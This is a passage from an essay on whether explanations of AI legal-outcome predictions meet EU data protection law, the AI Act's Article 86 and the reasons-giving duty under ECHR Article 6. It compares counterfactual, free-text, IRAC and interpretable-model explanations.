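The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. The statement about CK's high rating fails the test, however clearly the company wrote it. A complete record of the computation also fails, so the explanation has to simplify, but the ruling does not specify how much it may leave out. Richard de la Tour wanted the person to be able to verify a "causal link" between the method and the result, a phrase the court's digest doesn't repeat. Without a check of this kind, CK would have to trust the company's second explanation, as she had been expected to trust the first.

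Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), interpreted the ruling strictly. Two weeks later, it told the trade association for financial services that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation must address the individual's case. It added that it could fine companies that did not comply.

### Explaining by changing the data

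The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell someone like CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation gives the result of a counterfactual test. M. could be told in one sentence, "If Dr K. had not had the title 'Dr', the program would have predicted no violation." This would show the program's mistake without any mathematics, and an authority with access to the program could confirm it by running the case again without the title.

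However, the company chooses which change to report. It could instead tell M. that the prediction would have been different if staff had opened only one letter. That might also be true, but he would learn nothing about the title.

A true counterfactual can also mislead someone who treats it as a rule. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's account balance is too low. The applicant may assume that a higher balance will still be enough when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not be. A lawyer who used M.'s explanation to advise another prisoner would run the same risk.

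### Which duties could reach a legal predictor

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to the information they need to do so.

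*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the value of the GDPR's right to an explanation, partly because it covers only "solely" automated decisions, which excludes many cases. For example, a lawyer who reads a prediction and then forms a view of the case has not made a solely automated decision. The paper contrasts the GDPR with the modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, which gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when someone applies the results to them, whether or not the decision is solely automated.

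The limit is weaker than it looks. As Richard de la Tour explains, the Luxembourg court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A legal aid office might refuse to fund a complaint by the later prisoner, whose physiotherapist has no title, mainly because the program predicted no violation. The same reasoning could then make the prediction an automated decision, and its supplier would owe him an explanation.

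It is less clear how the law would apply if a judge relied on the program in the same way. *SCHUFA* was not about judges, and the GDPR lets states restrict access to data to protect judicial independence. Criminal courts mostly fall under a separate directive, so a program that predicts criminal sentences, like the Chinese ones, would raise different questions.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. A program that predicts the outcome for the judge would probably count as high-risk, unless it performed only a narrow or preparatory task. The same program used in a law firm would fall outside this entry.

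Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on a high-risk system's output. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whoever uses the system must explain its role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers more decisions than Article 22 because it includes those in which a person takes part, but it requires less explanation of the program. For example, a court could accurately describe the role a prediction played without knowing that the title "Dr" had caused the prediction.

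Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Holistic AI's copy of the amended timetable, *Article 113*, shows. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In application since May 2018 |
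| AI Act duties for systems that assist judges | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | Compliance due by 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but dependent on a classification that applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Human rights convention, Article 6 | In force |

The 2026 regulation does not amend Article 86. The right in that article applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that nobody can use the right against a court before then, but a claimant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The regulation does not amend the GDPR either, although the European Commission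 separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025.

### The reasons a court owes

Courts had to explain their decisions long before these rules existed. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and the Strasbourg court has long held that this requires courts to give reasons, although the article doesn't mention them. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish court had ordered a tenant's eviction without answering his argument that the landlord had sued too late. Nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it, so the Strasbourg court found a violation.

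Judges need not answer every point, and how much they must write depends on the kind of decision. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Strasbourg court accepted that a jury need not give reasons if other safeguards, such as the questions put to the jury, allow the accused to understand the verdict.

This duty falls on the court, whatever software it uses. If a judge copied GPT-5.4's analysis of *Tergek* into a judgment, the judge would be responsible for its omission of the workload of prison staff. If the government had relied on that workload as an argument, this omission could be a failure to give adequate reasons. But Article 6 is much closer to a demand for a good legal justification than to the Luxembourg court's "actually applied" standard, because it does not require judges to report what went through their minds.

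### Justification or cause

Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he waited for a hunch about how a case should end and then worked out the justification. The legal realists, who studied what courts do more than what they say, took such accounts seriously. If a judge's reasons can be acceptable even when they come after the decision, it may seem unfair to reject a program's explanation because it was produced after the prediction.

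The sociologist Elena Esposito makes a related argument in *Transparency versus Explanation* (2022). People explain themselves without disclosing what happens in their brains, and she thinks programs can likewise explain their results in terms the listener understands, without revealing how they work. She worries that explanations in law may be too precise and leave lawyers too little room to interpret and contest them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly argues that in consumer credit, an explanation for a borrower should describe how the system fits into the lender's decision procedure, but need not reveal the model's inner workings.

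M. can dispute the claim that the prison had no good reason to open his letters, but he could not use a table of network weights to argue his case before a judge.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, takes the other side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation produced separately from an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be as complex as the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader won't know which. She prefers models that people can read.

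One of her examples is a short rule that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the data she discusses, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts consult. Anyone can see that the rule treats young men differently from young women and object, but a persuasive essay about the defendant's record might leave that difference out.

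Rudin's example uses a table in which age and previous offences are already numbers, and the Dutch tort networks likewise received fault as a 1 or a 0. A court file is text, so somebody would first have to turn it into factors such as "staff had no ground for suspicion", and in M.'s case that finding is half the dispute. A readable rule can also be a poor legal reason, since a long record may predict another arrest without justifying detention. Rudin's supporters can reply that a readable rule at least lets people see this weakness.

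The comparison with judges has a weakness, because judges are answerable for the reasons they publish. If the court gave the scanner at the prison gate as its reason for ruling for M., and the scanner turned out not to exist, a higher court could overturn the judgment, even if the judge's hunch had come from something else. A judge who knows this may also abandon a hunch that "won't write", as lawyers put it. Refuting a program's written explanation doesn't change its prediction. Ye's model would produce reasons for the same charge again, because it starts from the charge.

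So an explanation written after the fact can serve a legal purpose if a person adopts it and the decision's validity depends on it. However, it won't expose a pattern across cases. Each judgment in favour of a prisoner who wrote to someone called "Dr" might contain good reasons, and no single appeal would reveal that the title had changed the prediction. Appeals can miss human prejudice in the same way. But a program, unlike a judge, can be rerun in seconds with one word changed, so there is less excuse for not checking it.

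The argument from judges also depends on the assumption that the program is deciding something, but M.'s lawyer wants a forecast. A good argument that the prison broke the law is useful for drafting, but to judge whether to trust the forecast, she needs to know what the program relied on.

### What each kind of rationale could satisfy

Marked passages are the most natural answer to the Luxembourg court's question about which data the program used. The stricter design by Jain and colleagues guarantees that the classifier received no other text. But the passages do not show how the program used them, so they would need an addition such as a counterfactual. Even with that addition, fragments like those MaRC produced would not be intelligible. Marked passages also could not serve as a court's reasons, because they contain no argument.

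A free-text explanation is easy to understand, which meets half of the *Dun & Bradstreet* test. The other half is that it must describe the procedure that produced the prediction. Text written to fit a charge that another program supplied does not do this, and a company that claimed it did would be repeating what happened to CK. The Chinese system that predicts the charge from its own written reasons comes closer to meeting this requirement, at least for the step from reasons to charge. A judge could also use a free-text explanation as a draft, after checking it against the file.

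An IRAC rationale suits the duty under Article 6 best, because an appeal court can see which rule the judge applied and where a step is missing. It would still need to include the losing side's main argument. The IRAC headings add nothing under the GDPR. In the Indian timber case, *Vichara*'s five-part explanation left out the comparison that produced the prediction.

Article 86 also requires an explanation of the program's role in the judgment. This would have to include whether the judge saw the prediction before or after forming a view, and what she did if she disagreed with it. No form of rationale contains this information, so only the court can supply it.
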